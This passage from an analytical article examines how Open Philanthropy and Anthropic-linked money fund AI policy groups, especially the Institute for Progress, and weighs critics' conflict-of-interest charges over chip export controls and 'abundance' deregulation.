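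Other people's shares may matter more. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Smith reported that Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, was likely to be one of two main channels for the new AI fortunes. It directed just over $1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of it from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and expected to give $2 billion in 2026, which is less than 2 percent of the founders' pledge. None of this is certain, because the pledges are "voluntary, revocable" and their value rises and falls with the share price (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Many employees also can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

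The conflict of interest has therefore changed since 2023. Moskovitz no longer stands to profit personally. He told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", an unusual statement for an investor on the day of a listing. But Coefficient Giving could soon depend on money from a company whose risks its grantees study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warned that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it had "basically no idea" how much money would come.

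### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the money came from. Venkatasubramanian called the network "all kind of hidden". Yet Bordelon found much of it on public websites, where Open Philanthropy described its grants and Horizon listed its fellows and their employers.

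A reader had to know where to look to find these connections. VentureBeat's reporter interviewed RAND researchers and Anthropic's security chief for an article on AI security and learned of their links to effective altruism only afterwards, from Politico and an internet search. Zwetsloot declined to say what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Alstott asked recipients to keep the licensing plan "off the public internet"; RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished. A senator's constituents could not easily have learned who paid the senator's AI adviser, though calling all this "hidden" would be too strong.

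### From AI models to chips

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in February 2024, applied the same argument to export controls. It complained that effective altruists had increased hostility towards China. It claimed that CSET appeared to have directed the chip controls of October 2022, because senior White House officials had come from CSET and had already written in favour of using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. This is good evidence that the officials believed in controls before they took office, but weak evidence that a donor gave them the idea.

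The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, returned to CSET in April 2026 with documents about one of those officials, Ben Buchanan. Matheny, then at the White House, had brought Buchanan in from CSET under a law that lets outside employers keep paying staff on loan to the government. The government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers paid his salary, not Open Philanthropy. The Examiner noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which in 2025 urged the Trump administration to keep chip controls. But Anthropic was less than two years old when Biden's officials wrote those controls. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner conceded that donors often back people who already agree with them.

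The largest fight came in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, a bill from Senator Jim Banks, a Republican close to Trump. It would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia stood to sell as much as $50 billion of AI chips to China over the following year, and its lobbyists told Republicans that the bill was the work of left-wing "doomers" linked to effective altruism. Banks called it an "America First amendment". Its supporters included the conservative think-tank leader Oren Cass and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. The Senate passed the act as part of its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version.

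The Washington Examiner reported that year that Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow. The office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The Examiner also found that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at BIS. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. Nvidia was in an awkward position to complain about outside money in Congress, since it had helped pay for the Senate's AI fellows in 2023.

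Critics have also accused Nvidia of applying pressure. A former OpenAI safety researcher who interviewed think-tank staff described widespread fear of retaliation among people who publish work against Nvidia's interests. The researcher reported rumours of attempted firings and hostile press coverage, but found no proof of wrongdoing. Several of Politico's sources had expressed a similar fear in 2023, asking for anonymity because they were afraid of losing money from funders linked to effective altruism.

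## Whether the argument applies to the Institute for Progress

IFP and its founders appear to have published no reply to the 2023 and 2024 coverage of Open Philanthropy. They had little reason to, since the main articles did not mention them. IFP's standing policy on donations is relevant to the same questions, though it is not a response to the press.

### IFP's funding rules

On its website, the Institute for Progress names four foundations as examples of its donors and says it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. It adds that unrestricted support lets its staff act on chances to change policy as soon as they come up.

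The ban on corporate money has some value in the dispute over chips, because it prevents IFP from accepting donations from companies on either side. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in exports to China, while the American AI companies that want the same chips have an interest in keeping them in the United States.

Disclosing who pays is different from being independent, though. An independent organization can reach a conclusion its donor dislikes without losing the money it needs to operate. IFP's disclosure is reasonable but limited. It lists the four foundations alphabetically, without amounts, so a reader would not guess that one of them probably paid for most of its work in 2023 and 2024. The Sloan Foundation, which comes first on the list, gave a project grant less than 3 percent the size of Open Philanthropy's second award. The list also leaves out early donors such as Emergent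 Ventures and the Collison brothers. IFP could fix its disclosure by publishing the amounts, but it would need more large donors to become more independent.

IFP's ban applies to companies but not to their shareholders, so a grant from Moskovitz's foundation broke no rule even while he held part of Anthropic. A nonprofit now holds those shares, but a rise in their value may still mean more money for the causes he supports, and the ban does not cover that either.

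Other nonprofits' rules have the same gap. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* compared several in early 2026. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Transformer's own publisher, the Tarbell Center, turns away both the leading AI developers and their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large labs. IFP's rule is broader than METR's in one way, because it covers every corporation, and narrower in another, because it does not mention executives. None of these rules, as Transformer describes them, would exclude an outside investor like Moskovitz. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

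### Direction and selection

The evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy's influence on IFP, as on its other grantees, comes more from choosing whom to fund than from telling grantees what to study or conclude.

There is very little evidence that Open Philanthropy directed IFP's work. Neither award's stated purpose mentioned chips, and IFP's main chip reports came out more than two years after the second award, according to the list on the Institute for Progress page *Tao Burga*. To direct the reports, Open Philanthropy would have had to foresee the dispute or step in later, and no grant agreement, email or former employee's account has surfaced to suggest that it did either. Unrestricted money also makes it harder for a funder to direct a grantee's work.

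But unrestricted money does not prevent selection, because the funder chooses whom to fund before it pays. A grantmaker that trusts a think tank's judgement does not need to specify the work.

The evidence for selection is much better. Open Philanthropy has written that regulation and institutional decay are "artificially creating scarcity, raising costs and slowing progress", and then cited its founding support for IFP as an example of its response. The two organisations also choose their subjects similarly. IFP asks whether an issue is important, tractable (open to progress now) and neglected by others, which Transformer describes as the key measures effective altruists use to decide where money should go. People who share a method will often choose the same subjects without being told to. IFP's hiring also followed the funder's network to some extent, since Tim Fist came from the Center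 for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

None of this is improper. Foundations nearly always support people they agree with, and those people remain free to say what they think. But the funder's opinions affect the debate as a whole, because groups it passes over have less money to hire staff and make their case. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A simpler explanation is that the funder doubts that a campaign for a pause would work.

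A grantee can also adjust its work, without being asked, in the hope of another grant. Open Philanthropy's three-year award dated from March 2023, so the three chip reports of 2025 probably came out in its last year, when IFP had most reason to think about renewal. The incentive was therefore real, but it is not clear that it favoured writing about chips. The natural source of a renewal was the new Abundance and Growth Fund. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) lists energy infrastructure, cheaper clinical trials and better government hiring among the possible subjects for new grants, but not export controls. A think tank that wanted only to please this fund would have had more reason to write about building permits than about chips. The funder's separate programme on AI risk might have valued the chip reports more, but neither of IFP's two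 large awards came from it.

### Matt Clancy's two roles

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, worked at IFP before joining Open Philanthropy in November 2022 as the first head of its innovation policy programme, according to Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy*. Four months later, that programme made the award that became IFP's main source of funding.

Clancy is still a non-resident senior fellow at IFP, according to Institute for Progress' *Matt Clancy*, and in September 2023 IFP published his report on how researchers and policymakers could work together better. IFP says these fellows give its staff "ongoing advice and mentorship", but does not say whether it pays them.

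He can't have decided the October 2021 award, which came a year before he joined Open Philanthropy. His part in the 2023 award is less clear. The head of a programme would normally recommend a grant of that size or supervise whoever did, and an Open Philanthropy job advertisement lists IFP among the grants of the programme he led. But the published entry for the award names no grantmaker, and work on it may have begun before he arrived. Neither organisation appears to have published a rule excluding him from decisions about IFP or said whether he recused himself.

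The question became more important in May 2025, when Open Philanthropy put Clancy permanently in charge of the $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, with "significant latitude to shift priorities". Any request from IFP for a renewal would most likely have gone to him. The announcement of his promotion mentions his IFP fellowship but not recusal.

Both organisations have disclosed the relationship, which is to their credit. The conflict of interest remains, because a grantmaker who advises a grantee may judge it too kindly, and outsiders still can't tell whether he has. This is more a reason to doubt Open Philanthropy's assessment of IFP than IFP's assessment of chips. Clancy writes about the economics of science, and nothing in the public record connects him to the chip reports. His career even suggests some influence in the opposite direction from the one Politico described, since Open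 Philanthropy hired him from IFP as the first head of its programme.

### The criticism of "abundance" funding

The critics who do name IFP object instead to the money behind "abundance", a loose movement that wants to remove barriers to building homes, energy projects and new technology. The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson made the idea famous with their 2025 book *Abundance*. The movement's most persistent critic is the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group that sees it as a way to sell deregulation to Democrats. The group is also a rival, since it believes the movement is trying to weaken progressives inside the party.

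Its most specific evidence about IFP appeared in The American Prospect in November 2024. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, a researcher at the Revolving Door Project, wrote that IFP had "a bevy of corporate ties" and gave these examples:

- IFP received $110,000 in 2022 from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that began with money from the industrialist Charles Koch. FAI's executive director sits on IFP's board.
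- Emergent Ventures, one of IFP's founding donors, belongs to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre that Koch also backs. It started with a grant from the investor Peter Thiel.
- Stapp and Watney both used to work at Mercatus.
- Other donors included Open Philanthropy, Patrick Collison, Schmidt Futures (the foundation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt) and, in the past, Sam Bankman-Fried.

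IFP does not seem to have responded to the article. Its website confirms the link to FAI. Zachary Graves of FAI is one of IFP's three outside board members.

These connections are real, but "corporate ties" is a loose name for them. The donors are foundations, other nonprofits and rich individuals, so none of the gifts breaks IFP's rule against corporate money, though they do show how easily a company's money could reach IFP through another nonprofit. The FAI grant was about 11 percent of the revenue IFP reported for 2022, which is a lot for a new organisation, but only about 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy has given IFP. Gyauch-Lewis also called IFP "extremely pro-crypto" based on one suggestion from each founder, although cryptocurrency is not among IFP's five policy areas.

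The founders' time at Mercatus is more informative because it suggests that Stapp and Watney were sceptical of regulation before Open Philanthropy funded them. This is better evidence that Open Philanthropy selected people who already held these views than that it directed their work.

The Revolving Door Project published two more reports in the weeks before the abundance movement's September 2025 conference. The first, written with the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, was about policy. In the announcement (Revolving Door Project, 2025), co-author Kenny Stancil called abundance "a corporate-backed effort to repackage and launder" unpopular free-market policies. The Open Markets Institute added that the movement's attacks on environmental law suited the fossil fuel and AI industries. The second report expanded on the *Prospect* article, covering the movement's organisations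 and their known funders. In its announcement, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (Revolving Door Project, 2025), Henry Burke said that most supporters were happy to share a stage with groups that took money from "big tech figures, oil barons, and committed Trump supporters". Neither announcement names IFP.

Alex Trembath, a supporter of the movement at the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, replied at the 2025 conference that abundance was "bottom-up" and that no donor had organised it. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* (2026) answered that a gathering of think tanks, officials and philanthropists is not a grassroots movement. This is a fair point about abundance in general, but the article does not discuss IFP either.

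Critics have sometimes overstated the sums. The New Republic credited Patrick Collison alone with the $60 million that several donors gave to the Abundance and Growth Fund. In June 2026 The American Prospect published leaked fundraising documents in which an organiser, Zack Rosen, claimed that billionaires had committed $260 million a year to abundance, $40 million of it from Moskovitz. Rosen told the magazine that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million in total. The Moskovitz figure also looks too high, because his foundation provided only half of the Abundance and Growth Fund, which totals $40 million a year if spread evenly over three years.

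The central charge, that donors are paying for deregulation, nevertheless fits IFP fairly well. Open Philanthropy has said publicly that it wants fewer regulatory barriers and that it backed IFP partly for that reason. The two sides disagree mainly about who benefits. The critics' case is strongest on data centres, which IFP wants to make quicker to build and which many people living nearby don't want. Their case is weaker on the rest of IFP's work, because larger federal research budgets and more visas for scientists are not deregulation in any ordinary sense.

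### Whether both charges can be true

The critics in Politico's reporting thought Open Philanthropy was paying for restrictions on AI, while the Revolving Door Project thinks much the same donors are paying to remove obstacles to its development. *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* described Nvidia's 2025 lobbying as part of a dispute between "accelerationists", who want faster AI development, and "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity.

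IFP fits neither label, because it kept working to speed up technology while it published the chip reports. On 21 October 2025 it proposed a crash programme to secure America's supply of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and four days later it argued against selling Blackwell chips to China. IFP would have been a poor choice for a donor who mainly wanted to slow AI down.

Both charges can be true of IFP because they concern different policies. A group can consistently want quick permits for data centres in Texas and a ban on selling the chips they use to buyers in Shenzhen. Both charges can also be true of the funder, which ran its programmes on innovation and AI risk side by side, with a slight overlap. Open Philanthropy's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative Abundance Conference* records $10,000 from the AI risk programme towards the abundance movement's conference. The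 sum is trivial, but it shows that the people who made grants on AI risk were not opposed to the movement.

The charge about AI restrictions needs the most adjustment to fit IFP. In 2023 the charge concerned licences for American developers, whereas IFP's chip reports call for limits on foreign sales. Those limits also have support well beyond effective altruism. FAI, which has Koch funding, published *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing* in the same year as IFP's Blackwell report. The charge would fit IFP if it said that Open Philanthropy's general support gave people who already favoured chip controls a larger staff and audience. That is plausible, and IFP's finances support it, but it is much milder than the claim that a billionaire bought a policy.

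The two charges concern policies that would both benefit American AI developers. Anthropic needs data centres quickly, and it benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Nvidia gains from more data centres but loses sales in China. IFP's positions therefore suit companies like Anthropic better than Nvidia, and IFP's largest known donor was an early investor in Anthropic. That is a good reason to check IFP's estimates, though it doesn't make them wrong. Anyone can check them, because IFP published its assumptions about growth, smuggling and Chinese production along with its results.
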